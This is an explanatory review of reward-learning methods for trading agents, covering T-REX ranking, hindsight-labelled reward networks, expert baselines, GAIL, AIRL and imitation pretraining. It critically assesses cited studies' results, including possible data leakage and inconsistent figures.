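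## Can imperfect experts teach a reward through rankings or feedback?

Most of the methods so far assume that an expert's trades were close to the best available. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter consider this assumption hardly appropriate in finance, and it also carries the expert's mistakes into the reward. Rankings can avoid both problems because they can be informative even when nobody traded well.

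### Learning from ranked trajectories

The best-known method of this kind is trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, or T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). The observer first puts the trajectories in order from worst to best. T-REX then looks for a reward function whose totals agree with that order. For two trajectories A and B, it models the chance that A ranks higher as

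P(A above B) = exp(total reward of A) / [exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B)]

Suppose a candidate reward function gives one fund's history a total of 1.0 and another's a total of 0.4. Then exp(1.0) is 2.72 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so the chance that the first fund ranks higher is 2.72/4.21, or 65%. This chance depends only on the difference between the two totals, which is 0.6 here.

The loss for each pair is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual ranking. If the first fund does rank higher, the loss is 0.44. If it ranks lower, the loss is 1.04. Training adjusts the reward function to make the sum of these losses as small as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each pair pushes the weights in the direction

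(1 − P) × (feature totals of the better trajectory − feature totals of the worse one)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the correct order. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. Maximum entropy IRL has a similar update, but it compares the expert's features with those the model expected, so it treats whatever the expert did as worth copying. T-REX rewards only what the better trajectories have more of than the worse ones.

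This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is also the usual basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT. People rank several of the chatbot's responses, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm such as PPO then trains the chatbot on the predicted rewards. T-REX uses the same mathematics for its reward model, but it accepts rankings from any source, including a formula, while RLHF needs them to come from people.

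A ranking of whole trajectories shows only that one fund's two years of trades were better than another's, not which months made them better. The model can learn this only by comparing many funds.

In tests on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues found that agents trained with T-REX performed significantly better than the trajectories it had learned from, at every stage of two movement tasks. T-REX didn't need to see the actions in those trajectories, only the resulting states. But robots are easy to rank, since one that covers more ground nearly always has a better gait. Funds are harder to rank because higher earnings over two years may not mean a better manager.

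### Ranking fund managers by their returns

Halperin, Liu and Zhang (2022) applied T-REX to 18 real mutual funds in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Asset Allocation Recommendations*. Six funds had the S&P 500 as their benchmark. The other twelve, seven growth funds and five value funds, had the Russell 3000, a broader index of US shares. The records gave each fund's monthly holdings, trades and cash flows from January 2017 to December 2019. The researchers used the first two years for training and the third for testing.

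They had too little data to model thousands of separate stocks, so they added up each fund's holdings in 11 standard industry sectors. For the same reason, they replaced the neural network of the original T-REX with a formula that has four parameters:

R = −E[(target − next value)²] − λ · (total trades − cash flow)² − ω · (sum of squared trades)

target = ρ · benchmark + (1 − ρ) · η · current value

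This is a simpler version of the reward Dixon and Halperin used for retirement savers, but two symbols have new meanings. The parameter ρ is now the weight on the benchmark instead of on the current portfolio, and λ sets the penalty on trades whose total differs from the money available, which is the cash clients paid in minus any increase in the fund's own cash. As before, η is the desired growth and ω sets the cost of trading.

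Within each group, the researchers ranked the funds by total return over the training period, and T-REX found the four reward parameters that best reproduced the ranking. The G-Learner, the portfolio algorithm described earlier, then computed the best trades for that reward.

| | S&P 500 funds | Russell growth funds | Russell value funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funds | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| ρ (weight on the benchmark) | 0.951 | 0.186 | 0.584 |
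| η (desired growth) | 1.247 | 1.532 | 1.210 |
| λ (penalty for mismatched cash) | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| ω (trading cost) | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Ranking accuracy, training | 91.1% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| Ranking accuracy, test | 83.2% | 79.6% | 83.2% |

Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better performer received the higher total reward, so guessing would score 50%. The two Russell values of ρ are swapped between the paper's text and its table.

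Halperin, Liu and Zhang read the parameters as descriptions of the managers: the S&P 500 funds aim to track their benchmark closely, and the growth funds expect the fastest growth, as their name suggests. But the values look odd as goals, because the formula applies η every month. If a growth fund and its benchmark are both worth $100, the target for the following month is 0.186 × 100 + 0.814 × 1.532 × 100, or about $143. No manager expects to make 43% in a month. With a target this far out of reach, the agent mostly learns from the squared penalty that more money is better, which it would also learn from a ranking by return.

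This also makes the ranking accuracy less impressive. A fund's holdings grow when its investments do well, so the records that the reward function scores already contain much of the information needed to rank funds by return. The accuracy shows that a four-parameter formula can reproduce that ranking, including in a new year, but it is weak evidence about what the managers wanted.

The number of comparisons is also unclear. Six funds make only 15 pairs, and no number of correct pairs out of 15 gives 83.2%. The researchers probably compared many shorter stretches of the same histories. These stretches would overlap, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of separate funds.

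In the second stage, the G-Learner trained on data from 2017 and 2018 and then managed a copy of each fund through 2019. It started from the fund's real holdings and changed only the sector weights, keeping the manager's choice of stocks within each sector. It beat the managers of 16 of the 18 funds; the exceptions were one growth fund and one value fund. The paper shows the size of the gains only in charts.

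The advantage followed a similar path in the training and test periods for about seven months, then the two diverged. For the value funds, the difference was so large after the eighth month that the researchers left the later months off the chart. They conclude that the policy works for up to six months and recommend retraining it when results begin to drift. They leave it to those implementing the policy to check market impact and whether the recommended trades are feasible, so a real fund would probably have gained less.

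The results don't include a G-Learner with guessed values for its four parameters, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rankings and how much came from the G-Learner itself, which also had forecasts of each sector's return. US shares rose by about 30% in 2019, so almost any reward that favoured growth might have done well.

### What a ranking by return teaches

One objection to this design is that returns reflect luck as well as skill. Suppose one manager's expected return is one percentage point a year higher than another's, and the yearly gap between their returns has a standard deviation of five points. After two years, the better manager will be ahead only about 61% of the time. An observer would need about 68 years of returns to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly.

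T-REX can tolerate some wrong rankings because its formula treats each ranking as uncertain. If the mistakes are independent, they tend to cancel out as the number of comparisons grows. But funds that trade in the same market share much of their luck. If shares rise for two years, funds that took more risk will tend to rank above cautious ones, and the resulting mistakes will not cancel out. Adding years in which the market fell might correct this, but adding more funds from the same two years would not.

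Halperin, Liu and Zhang rank by return anyway, for several reasons. Nobody can check whether a manager's trades were optimal, because the market can't be rerun with different ones. Methods that assume the trades were optimal may also reproduce the manager's psychological biases. Managers judge their own success by return, and the researchers say their method would also work with a risk-adjusted measure such as the Sharpe ratio.

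Having few parameters is another advantage of the design. The reward has no separate weight for each sector, so it can't learn to value technology shares in themselves just because they did well in 2017, as a neural network easily could. Luck can still affect how strongly the reward favours growth or departures from the benchmark, but there are fewer ways for it to do so.

Their argument that the method has a built-in "floor" is less convincing. They write that it is guaranteed to match each fund's performance, at least on the training data, because it could always copy the fund's trades. But the G-Learner maximises the recovered reward, not the return, so it could choose trades that score better on the reward but earn less than the manager's. Two of the funds beat it in the test year.

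Ranking by return also makes the reward describe the researchers' goal rather than the managers'. A manager whose clients want safety may deliberately accept a lower return, and will rank lower as a result. The researchers set the goal when they chose the ranking, much as a designer does when writing a reward by hand, and T-REX turned that goal into a monthly score.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses several trading strategies as its experts, not people. It weights each strategy in proportion to its Sharpe ratio and gives no weight to strategies with a negative ratio. For example, Sharpe ratios of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3 give weights of two-thirds, one-third and zero. This prevents a strategy from dominating just because it took large risks, and it is less drastic than using only the best strategy.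 But a Sharpe ratio is partly luck, so a strategy that happened to suit the training years will get more weight than it deserves.

### A human expert who turns out to be a formula

*R-DDQN* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents its trading system as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a neural network learns a reward from expert demonstrations and then trains a trading agent. But the demonstrations came from a formula that used later prices, not from human traders.

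For each day, the formula finds the largest percentage rise and the largest percentage fall from that day's price over the following m days. Suppose these are 3% and 2%. The rise is larger, so a long position scores +3 and a short position scores −3. Staying out of the market scores a constant minus the distance between the two extremes, which is 5 here. If the constant is 4, staying out scores −1. (The printed conditions overlap when the price both rises and falls, but using the larger move seems to be the intention.)

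These scores are hindsight labels, meaning they depend on what happened afterwards. They are also generous. The long position scores +3 even if the price reaches its high on the second day and ends the period below its starting point, as if the trader had sold at the high.

The reward network sees the past prices and volumes and tries to predict the scores for holding, buying and selling. The training procedure converts the three labels into proportions with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each label by the sum of the exponentials. Labels of −1, 3 and −3 become about 2%, 98% and 0.2%. It converts the network's three predictions in the same way and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

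loss = −Σ (proportion from the label) · ln(proportion from the prediction)

As with pairwise rankings, the loss depends only on differences, so all three predictions for a day could be too high by the same amount. This shouldn't affect the choice of trades, since the system assumes the agent's trades don't move prices, and every policy would receive the same extra reward.

The trading agent is a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action and uses two neural networks to avoid overestimating it. Zhou and colleagues trained it on data from 2007 to 2020 and tested it on 2021 and 2022, charging 0.3% per transaction. The table compares the total returns over those two years. In the third column, the agent received the formula's score as its reward, with no reward network.

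| Asset | Buying and holding | Agent rewarded by the formula | Agent rewarded by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng index | −5.5% | 577% | 601% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.8% | 709% | 790% |
| S&P 500 | 0.05% | 331% | 460% |
| Google | −1.1% | 1,425% | 1,502% |
| Microsoft | 0.8% | 563% | 944% |
| Intel | −9.9% | 984% | 1,137% |

The paper's headline result is a 1,502% return on Google. The agent multiplied its money by 16 in 24 months, while the share price barely changed overall. It made 114 transactions, gaining an average of about 2.5% on each after costs. Its largest drawdown was under 5%, compared with 44% for the shares.

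The agent that used the formula directly had already made 1,425%, so these returns didn't come mainly from the reward network. The network did help on all six assets, most of all on Microsoft, but it is unclear why. Zhou and colleagues chose the type of network that matched the training labels best, with an average accuracy of 90%. It was only 69% accurate on the test labels, slightly worse than the two types they rejected. A network that has memorised most of its training labels should give the agent roughly the same rewards as the formula.

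### When is it fair to use later prices?

It is legitimate to train an agent using later prices, because every forecasting model learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. An agent trained on data up to 2020 may learn from anything that happened by the end of that year. The test is fair if, on each day in 2021 and 2022, the agent sees only what a trader could have known that day. The agent doesn't need the reward network during the test, so the hindsight labels need not leak into the test.

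But information can leak in other ways. Labels for the last few days of 2020 depend on prices in January 2021 unless the researchers drop those days, though this would probably have little effect. The weekly data are a more serious concern. The agent's inputs include weekly opening, high, low and closing prices as well as daily ones. If Monday's input includes the bar for the week that has just begun, the agent receives Friday's closing price four days early. The paper's definition of the weekly inputs doesn't rule this out, and Zhou and colleagues report that adding weekly data significantly improved performance.

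The way they scaled the data could also leak information. They subtracted the dataset's mean from each price and divided by the standard deviation. If the averages for the test data covered all of 2021 and 2022, the scaled price on any given day would show how that day's price compared with later ones.

At least one choice did depend on the test results. The researchers picked the agent's network by comparing three types on the Hang Seng index, and the winner's figures in that comparison are identical to its figures in the final test. Choosing the network this way can't explain the size of the returns, since the other two types made 392% and 417%, but it means the Hang Seng result isn't an independent test of the chosen network.

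Some of the benchmark figures are wrong as well. For buying and holding Intel shares, the paper gives a total return of −9.9% over two years and an annualised return of −49.35%, which can't both be true. The agent's results were sensitive to the simulation's rules. Adding the costs of short selling cut its return on the Hang Seng index from 601% to 366%, and banning short selling cut it to 129%.

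The 1,502% return more likely reflects an error than a very good trader, until someone reproduces it with strictly dated inputs. It also provides no evidence about human feedback, because no humans gave feedback.

### A reward that can overrule its expert

*A Self-Rewarding Mechanism in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading Strategy Optimization* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again takes its "expert knowledge" from formulas. One is the formula from R-DDQN. Another divides the average return over the following days by its standard deviation, like a short-term Sharpe ratio, and a third uses the return on the position held. This time, the reward network learns alongside the trading agent, and the agent receives the higher of the formula's score and the network's prediction.

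Using the higher of the formula's score and the network's prediction weakens the feedback. If the formula gives a trade −3 and the network predicts +1, the agent receives +1, so a bad trade is rewarded. The network then trains on its own prediction of +1, which does nothing to correct the mistake. It learns from the formula only when the formula's score is higher than its prediction. Double DQN is designed to prevent overestimation, but this rule introduces a new source of it.

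The reported returns are nevertheless high. The study tested the system on six stock indices from 2021 to 2023. On the Nasdaq Composite, the system returned 1,124%, compared with 816% for an agent that used the formula alone. The gap was much smaller on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, where the returns were 305% and 295%. The paper's conclusion gives the system's Dow return as 436%, without explaining the discrepancy.

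Another of its results casts doubt on the earlier system, R-DDQN. On the Dow, an agent whose reward network was fully trained before the agent started learning, as in R-DDQN, returned 209%, less than the 295% from using the formula directly. So, as one would expect, fitting a network to a known formula doesn't reliably improve on the formula. A reward model is useful when the judgement behind it is hard to write down, as a person's may be, but here the judgement was already written as a formula.

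### An expert with perfect foresight

Goluža, Kovačević and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm as the expert in *Robot See, Robot Do*, partly to avoid the biases of human traders. The paper belongs to a line of work in which the training expert has access to future prices. In *Reinforcement Learning with Expert Trajectory For Quantitative Trading* (2021), for example, the expert can always take the correct action, and the agent learns from the expert's trades as well as its own.

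The expert in *Robot See, Robot Do* uses a complete price series to find the trades that would have made the most money after commission. At each minute, it calculates the highest return possible so far if it is now in the market, and the highest if it is now out. Each figure depends only on the two from the minute before, so the expert doesn't have to try every combination of trades. At the end, it traces the best path backwards and labels each minute "in" or "out". A higher commission produces fewer and longer trades.

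The agent can also only be in or out. Its reward is

reward = agent's profit after costs − expert's profit

Subtracting the expert's profit from the agent's leaves the best policy unchanged, because the expert's profit is the same whatever the agent does. It therefore doesn't teach the agent to copy the expert. Suppose the price rises by $2 in a minute when the expert is in the market. Ignoring costs, the agent scores 0 if it is also in the market and −2 if it is out. With profit alone, it would score 2 and 0, so being in the market is better by $2 under both rewards.

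The expert can change how noisy the reward is. If a price rises or falls by $1 with equal probability, an agent rewarded with profit scores +1 or −1 when it is in the market and 0 when it is out. After subtracting the expert's profit, it scores 0 or −1 in either position. If the agent is in the market half the time, this cuts the variance of its reward from 0.5 to 0.25. Goluža and colleagues call the subtraction a baseline, the usual name for a quantity that steadies learning without changing the goal.

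The tests used minute-by-minute prices for gold, S&P 500 and crude oil futures. The agent trained on a year of data at a time, with the next three months for choosing settings and the three after that for testing. The test periods covered 388 trading days from October 2022 to March 2024. Every strategy closed its positions by the end of each day, including the one that bought each morning.

| Market | Profit minus expert's profit | Profit only | Buying each morning |
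|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: annual return (Sharpe ratio) | 3.4% (0.69) | 2.0% (0.47) | 1.3% (0.20) |
| S&P 500: annual return (Sharpe ratio) | 11.0% (1.28) | 8.8% (1.20) | 10.3% (0.99) |
| Crude oil: annual return (Sharpe ratio) | −6.5% (−0.48) | −12.8% (−1.71) | −22.9% (−1.09) |

These returns are far more believable than 1,502%, although the expert had as much foresight as the formula in R-DDQN. The new reward did best in all three markets, but the gains for gold and the S&P 500 are small for 18 months of data. It also led to larger drawdowns than profit alone in the S&P 500 and oil. The comparison may have slightly favoured the new reward, because the researchers could choose from 64 combinations of commission settings for it and at most eight for profit alone.

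They also tried an agent rewarded only with the expert's profit, but it did so badly that they left it out of their tables. This is unsurprising, because the expert's profit is the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Do professionals train any trading agents?

In the systems above, feedback comes from realised returns, formulas or algorithms with access to future data. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter only suggest having a portfolio manager rank an agent's proposals. There seem to be no published studies from 2025 or 2026 in which professionals ranked or corrected trades to train an agent, although such a study would be easy to miss, and trading firms may do this privately. In the University of Malta master's thesis *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, Darmanin (2025) thanks expert reviewers for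 their feedback, but advice on a research project is different from judgements used to train a reward.

Trading agents based on language models can explain their trades and take advice in ordinary language, but most of the feedback they receive comes from software. In *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025), a language model compares the other agents' predictions each day with what the market did. A second component offers weekly advice, but its suggestions are hardcoded and "designed to emulate a human-in-the-loop approach".

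*ACE-Trader* (2026) labels its agents' choices as good or bad according to differences in return. Small networks then learn to predict how likely a choice is to be labeled good, while the language models don't change. The system ignores differences close to zero. This is sensible because a tiny gain is almost no evidence about the quality of a decision, but a large gain can also be luck.

*EvolveTrade* (2026) addresses that problem more directly. It notes that a gain may come from sound analysis or from "favorable noise", and a loss from careless research or an unavoidable shock. The system therefore stores the agent's reasons for each allocation with the result, and looks for weaknesses in both the procedure and the outcome. This could help it recognise a bad decision that happened to make money, but only if the stated reasons are the real ones. A language model can give a plausible explanation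 that had little to do with its choice.

Human judgement could add most in the same place. A professional who looks at a proposed trade before knowing the result can object that it is too large for the client or relies on a doubtful forecast. Ranking trades by return would take decades to reveal the same problem. A study would have to hide later prices from the rankers, since anyone who knows that a share later doubled will find it hard to call the purchase reckless. It should also show them some pairs twice. If they reverse their own rankings a third of the time, the reward model can't be expected to match their rankings much more consistently than they do themselves.

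The rankings would still contain the biases that Halperin, Liu and Zhang hoped to avoid by using returns. A manager who sells winners too early may also rank early sales highly. A firm could look for such biases by checking whether the trades its managers preferred later did worse, but it would need a long record to be sure.

Halperin, Kolm and Ritter also discuss a newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the agent on people's rankings without first fitting a reward model. They consider it more robust and efficient for finance because it replaces several stages of training with one. But DPO leaves no separate reward function for a risk manager to inspect or for the firm to reuse when trading costs change.

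Group preference optimisation is for cases where several people's preferences count, such as a pension fund with different groups of members. It looks for the policy that would beat every alternative in a majority vote, but such a policy doesn't always exist. Suppose one trustee ranks shares first, bonds second and property third, another ranks bonds first, property second and shares third, and a third ranks property first, shares second and bonds third. A majority then prefers shares to bonds, bonds to property, and property to shares. No reward can agree with all three votes, however much feedback the trustees give, so they would have to settle the question themselves.

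## Do adversarial methods recover a reward or only copy behaviour?

Rankings and ratings need a person or a formula to judge the trades, but adversarial methods need only the expert's records and a market, usually simulated, where the agent can practise. They train two neural networks together, a discriminator and the agent. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's trades from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its trades as the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

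### Learning to pass for the expert

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL, the best-known version, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They noticed that researchers often judged IRL algorithms by how well the resulting agents acted, and asked why an algorithm should work out a reward if the goal was imitation. Behavioural cloning already skips the reward, but its errors can build up. A clone that buys one unit too many has an inventory the expert never held, so the records don't show what to do next and its next mistake may be larger. A GAIL agent practises in the market, so it can learn to get back to positions the expert held.

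Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent trades, and the program records each state and action.
2. The discriminator learns to output D, the probability that a state and action came from the expert.
3. The agent receives a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each action, which is higher for actions that look like the expert's.
4. The agent changes its policy slightly to earn more of this reward.

(Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the agent produced the action, but the reward is the same.)

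Ideally, training ends when the agent reaches each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. This is a stricter requirement than that of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matches only feature totals. Two traders in an earlier example had the same feature totals, but a discriminator that receives the inventory as an input could easily tell them apart, because only one ever held three units.

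On simulated robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recorded examples. It matched the expert at controlling a humanoid, where cloning never got above 60%. But it needed about as much practice as the expert needed to learn the task from the true reward. Practice is a particular problem in trading because records don't show how the market would have responded to different orders, so researchers have to build a simulator or assume that the agent's trades don't move prices.

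### Why GAIL's reward doesn't last

GAIL's reward depends on the agent as well as the expert. Suppose a trader with no position buys three times out of four and otherwise holds, and the agent reaches this state as often as the trader does. The best possible discriminator then outputs

D = trader's frequency / (trader's frequency + agent's frequency)

| How often the agent buys | D for buying | D for holding | Reward for buying | Reward for holding |
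|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Buying earns more when the agent buys too rarely, and holding earns more when it buys too often, although the trader's preferences haven't changed. The reward corrects the agent's current errors, so once the agent matches the trader, both actions earn 0.69 and the reward carries no information.

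If a firm used the final discriminator to train a new agent, every action would earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one trade to another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator "unsuitable as a reward" for this reason. In practice, the discriminator's output won't be exactly one half everywhere, but the remaining differences mostly reflect what the original agent still gets wrong. GAIL still does what Ho and Ermon intended, which was to learn a policy without recovering a reward.

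### How AIRL separates out a reward

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still be useful after training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the agent's own probabilities into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s. The program already knows this, so the discriminator only has to learn f. The agent's reward is

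ln D − ln(1 − D) = f − ln π(a | s)

When the agent matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, and the agent's reward is zero. But D can be one half only if exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking the action. In the example, f must be ln 0.75 ≈ −0.29 for buying and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for holding. The difference is 1.10, the same as in the earlier maximum entropy IRL result for odds of 3 to 1. Unlike GAIL's reward, f therefore still reflects how strongly the expert prefers buying.

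But f still mixes the trader's preferences with the market's dynamics. It measures an action's advantage, which is how good the action is, counting all later rewards, compared with the value of the current state. In the earlier example, the odds of holding over buying were 2, 5.5 or 2.4 to 1, depending on how many steps were left and whether the trader could sell. The gap in f between holding and buying would therefore be 0.69, 1.70 or 0.88, even though the trader's preferences did not change.

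AIRL deals with this by splitting f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The reward term g scores the current state s. The shaping term h adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a shaping term of this form never changes which policy is best, as Fu and colleagues explain. In AIRL, h is meant to account for the value of future opportunities, leaving only the reward in g.

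Suppose a trader can be long one unit or flat (holding nothing) at each step, can switch at no cost, and chooses to be long three times out of four whatever the current position. With γ equal to 1, the values are:

| Move | f | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flat | −1.39 | g(flat) |
| Stay long | −0.29 | g(long) |
| Buy | −0.29 | g(flat) + h(long) − h(flat) |
| Sell | −1.39 | g(long) + h(flat) − h(long) |

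The first two rows give g directly. Being long is worth 1.10 more per step than being flat, and the other two rows fit if h is also 1.10 higher for being long. As with rankings, only the differences matter.

The split is useful when conditions change. Suppose the trader always bought with limit orders, and these stop filling. A reward that depended on the action would still be −0.29 for each unfilled order, so the agent would have little reason to try a market order. Under g, the agent gets the higher reward only when it is long.

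Fu and colleagues prove that g can match the true reward, up to a constant. Their conditions include predictable dynamics, which rule out random prices, and a true reward that depends only on the state, which rules out most trading fees. They also found that, during training, the reward can lose the signals that guided earlier versions of the agent, which makes the final reward hard to use for training a new agent from scratch. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on actions from the previous 20 rounds.

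In simulated tests, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well when conditions stayed the same. When a wall in a maze was moved, GAIL's policy failed because its old path was blocked, while a new agent trained with AIRL's reward found the way round. Another test disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. A new agent scored 130 with AIRL's reward and 316 with the true reward, while GAIL's old policy scored −59. A good test of a recovered reward is therefore to freeze it, change the conditions and train a new agent with it.

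### AIRL in a compressed order book

Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces*, tried AIRL on a market model. They trained the model on real order-book data for Tencent shares in Hong Kong from 60 trading days between January and March 2018, and used the next 20 trading days, in April, for testing.

The agent needed a market that would respond to its trades, so the researchers simulated one with neural networks. Each state contained the ten latest updates to three levels of the order book. The first network compressed this state from 120 numbers to 12, and the second predicted a range of possible next states from the current state and the agent's action. A regression model then predicted the reward for each action.

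The researchers trained three expert agents in this artificial market, each with a different reinforcement learning algorithm: A2C, double DQN and policy gradient. Each expert produced 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps. AIRL and GAIL then learned from these trajectories for 200 rounds. The researchers ran the new policies in a market model based on the April data and measured recovery as the share of the expert's total reward that each policy earned.

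| Expert | Expert's total reward | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Double DQN | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

AIRL beat GAIL with all three experts but earned only about half as much as the two better experts. It earned 85% as much as the policy gradient expert, but that expert earned very little, and AIRL earned nearly twice as much when it learned from A2C instead.

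Roa-Vicens and colleagues attribute AIRL's lead to a reward that is robust to changes in the market, and prices and volatility did differ between the two periods. But they scored the policies that AIRL and GAIL had learned from the January-to-March trajectories. They didn't use AIRL's reward to train a new agent for April, so AIRL may just have been better at copying the experts. They also knew the reward used to train the experts, but they don't report how closely AIRL's reward resembled it.

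Behavioural cloning would have been a useful comparison. Each expert supplied 100,000 recorded choices, and Ho and Ermon found that cloning did well on several tasks given enough data. If a clone had also earned half the expert's reward, there would be little reason to think AIRL had learned more than how to copy.

### Imitation as a starting point

BRaG, the system of Orra and colleagues, uses GAIL to give a trading agent a better start. Each version of the agent trades 30 shares from one market: the US, the UK, India or Taiwan. Its five experts are four technical rules and an agent trained with PPO:

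- Time-series momentum buys shares that have risen and sells shares that have fallen.
- Cross-sectional momentum buys the shares that have risen most compared with the others and sells those that have done worst.
- A moving-average rule buys when the recent average price is above a longer-term average.
- A Bollinger Bands rule bets that a price unusually far from its recent average will move back.
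- The PPO agent learned to trade by reinforcement learning.

BRaG gives each expert a weight that depends on its Sharpe ratio, then combines the experts' behaviour into a Wasserstein barycenter, a type of average for whole distributions. If one expert with a weight of two-thirds makes trades of 0, 3 and 6 shares, and another with a weight of one-third makes trades of 3, 6 and 12, the barycenter averages the smallest trades, then the middle ones, then the largest, which gives 1, 4 and 8. BRaG does this for states and actions together, along many random directions, and adjusts any trade the agent couldn't afford.

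The result is a "pseudo-expert" whose trades may not match those of any real expert. After a share price jumps, a momentum rule tends to buy and the Bollinger rule tends to sell, so averaging them may produce very little trading. The pseudo-expert may be worth copying, but there is no particular reason to think it has a coherent reward to recover.

GAIL first trains the agent to imitate the pseudo-expert on data from 2010 to 2020. PPO then trains the same agent on data from 2021 to 2023, using a hand-written reward, the percentage change in portfolio value after costs. The test period runs from January 2024 to September 2025.

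A separate rule limits drawdown throughout. BRaG predicts the portfolio's next value, cautiously assuming that each share's return will be one standard deviation below its 20-day average. The predicted drawdown may exceed the current one by at most a tenth of the gap between the current drawdown and the limit. If the limit is 15% and the portfolio is 5% below its peak, the predicted drawdown can be at most 6%. If a trade would break this rule, BRaG replaces it with the closest trade that doesn't. The rule relies on a forecast, so losses can still exceed the limit. BRaG's maximum drawdown in Taiwan was 28.4%, although the loosest limit in the paper's experiments on Dow shares was 20%.

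BRaG had the highest return and Sharpe ratio in all four markets. On the Dow shares, it returned 54.0%, compared with 30.6% for buying and holding. Its lead over the next-best Sharpe ratio ranged from 0.07 on the Dow to 0.26 in London, though 21 months is a short time for telling such gaps from luck. Orra and colleagues also tested versions of the system on the Dow shares:

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
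|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54.0% | 1.472 | 18.0% |
| No GAIL pretraining | 33.5% | 1.245 | 15.8% |
| No fine-tuning on returns | 42.4% | 1.335 | 17.0% |
| No drawdown control | 53.0% | 1.258 | 25.9% |
| Barycenter with equal weights | 48.5% | 1.281 | 20.1% |
| Pooled trades, weighted by Sharpe ratio | 50.2% | 1.388 | 18.9% |
| Pooled trades with equal weights | 46.4% | 1.285 | 20.2% |
| Best single expert | 27.2% | 1.205 | 15.0% |

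Imitation seems to help as a starting point. Removing it reduced the return more than any other single change to the training process, and imitation alone did better than fine-tuning alone. But the choice of expert matters a lot. An agent that began by imitating the best single expert did worse than one that skipped imitation, even though both then learned from real returns.

The benefit may come partly from the extra data. The GAIL stage covers 11 years of prices and the fine-tuning stage only three, so removing GAIL may also have removed most of the agent's experience. A fairer comparison would train the agent on returns for all 14 years. Diversification could also explain some of the gain. Even without fine-tuning, the agent earned more than any of the five experts, but the paper doesn't report what an investor would have earned by dividing money among them.

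Orra and colleagues conclude that the barycenter does more than favour the better experts, but the evidence is mixed. With equal weights, it had almost the same Sharpe ratio as pooling the experts' trades, 1.281 against 1.285. With Sharpe-based weights, it scored 1.472 against 1.388, a gap only slightly larger than the full system's standard deviation of 0.06 across five training runs.

None of these results shows that BRaG recovered a reward. The paper describes GAIL as recovering an "implicit reward function", but BRaG uses that reward only in the first stage, and the agent then learns from a reward that its designers wrote. The better the imitation, the closer the GAIL reward would be to a constant. To test recovery, the researchers would have had to train a new agent on the discriminator's reward alone.

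### Other trading systems between copying and recovery

Li, Chen and Yang's *FlowHFT* (2025) is close to pure copying. They simulated 324 kinds of market, varying the trend, volatility, price jumps and order flow. In each, they tried four market-making strategies, three based on mathematical formulas and one trained with PPO, and used the best as the expert. This gave 3.24 million state-action pairs.

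FlowHFT copies the expert's quotes without inferring a reward. It uses flow matching, which trains a neural network to turn random numbers into quotes like the expert's. During training, the program draws a random sequence of quotes, picks a point on the straight line between it and the expert's sequence, and trains the network to predict the direction from that point to the expert's sequence. To trade, the network starts with new random quotes and moves them in small steps along the directions it predicts. It plans several quotes ahead, which Li and colleagues think reduces the build-up of errors that affects ordinary cloning.

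One experiment confirms that FlowHFT depends on its experts. In a volatile, busy market, a version that copied random actions lost money, while one that copied a good formula made 22.6, compared with the formula's own 25.1. To improve on the experts, Li and colleagues shift the finished quotes by amounts chosen on validation data. In the same market, this raised profit from 22.0 to 25.8 for the version that had learned from all the experts. Even with this adjustment, FlowHFT doesn't always make more profit than the best expert, although Li and colleagues say it consistently beats that expert. In one volatile market with an upward trend, FlowHFT made 27.5 and the PPO expert made 30.7, although FlowHFT had a much better Sharpe ratio.

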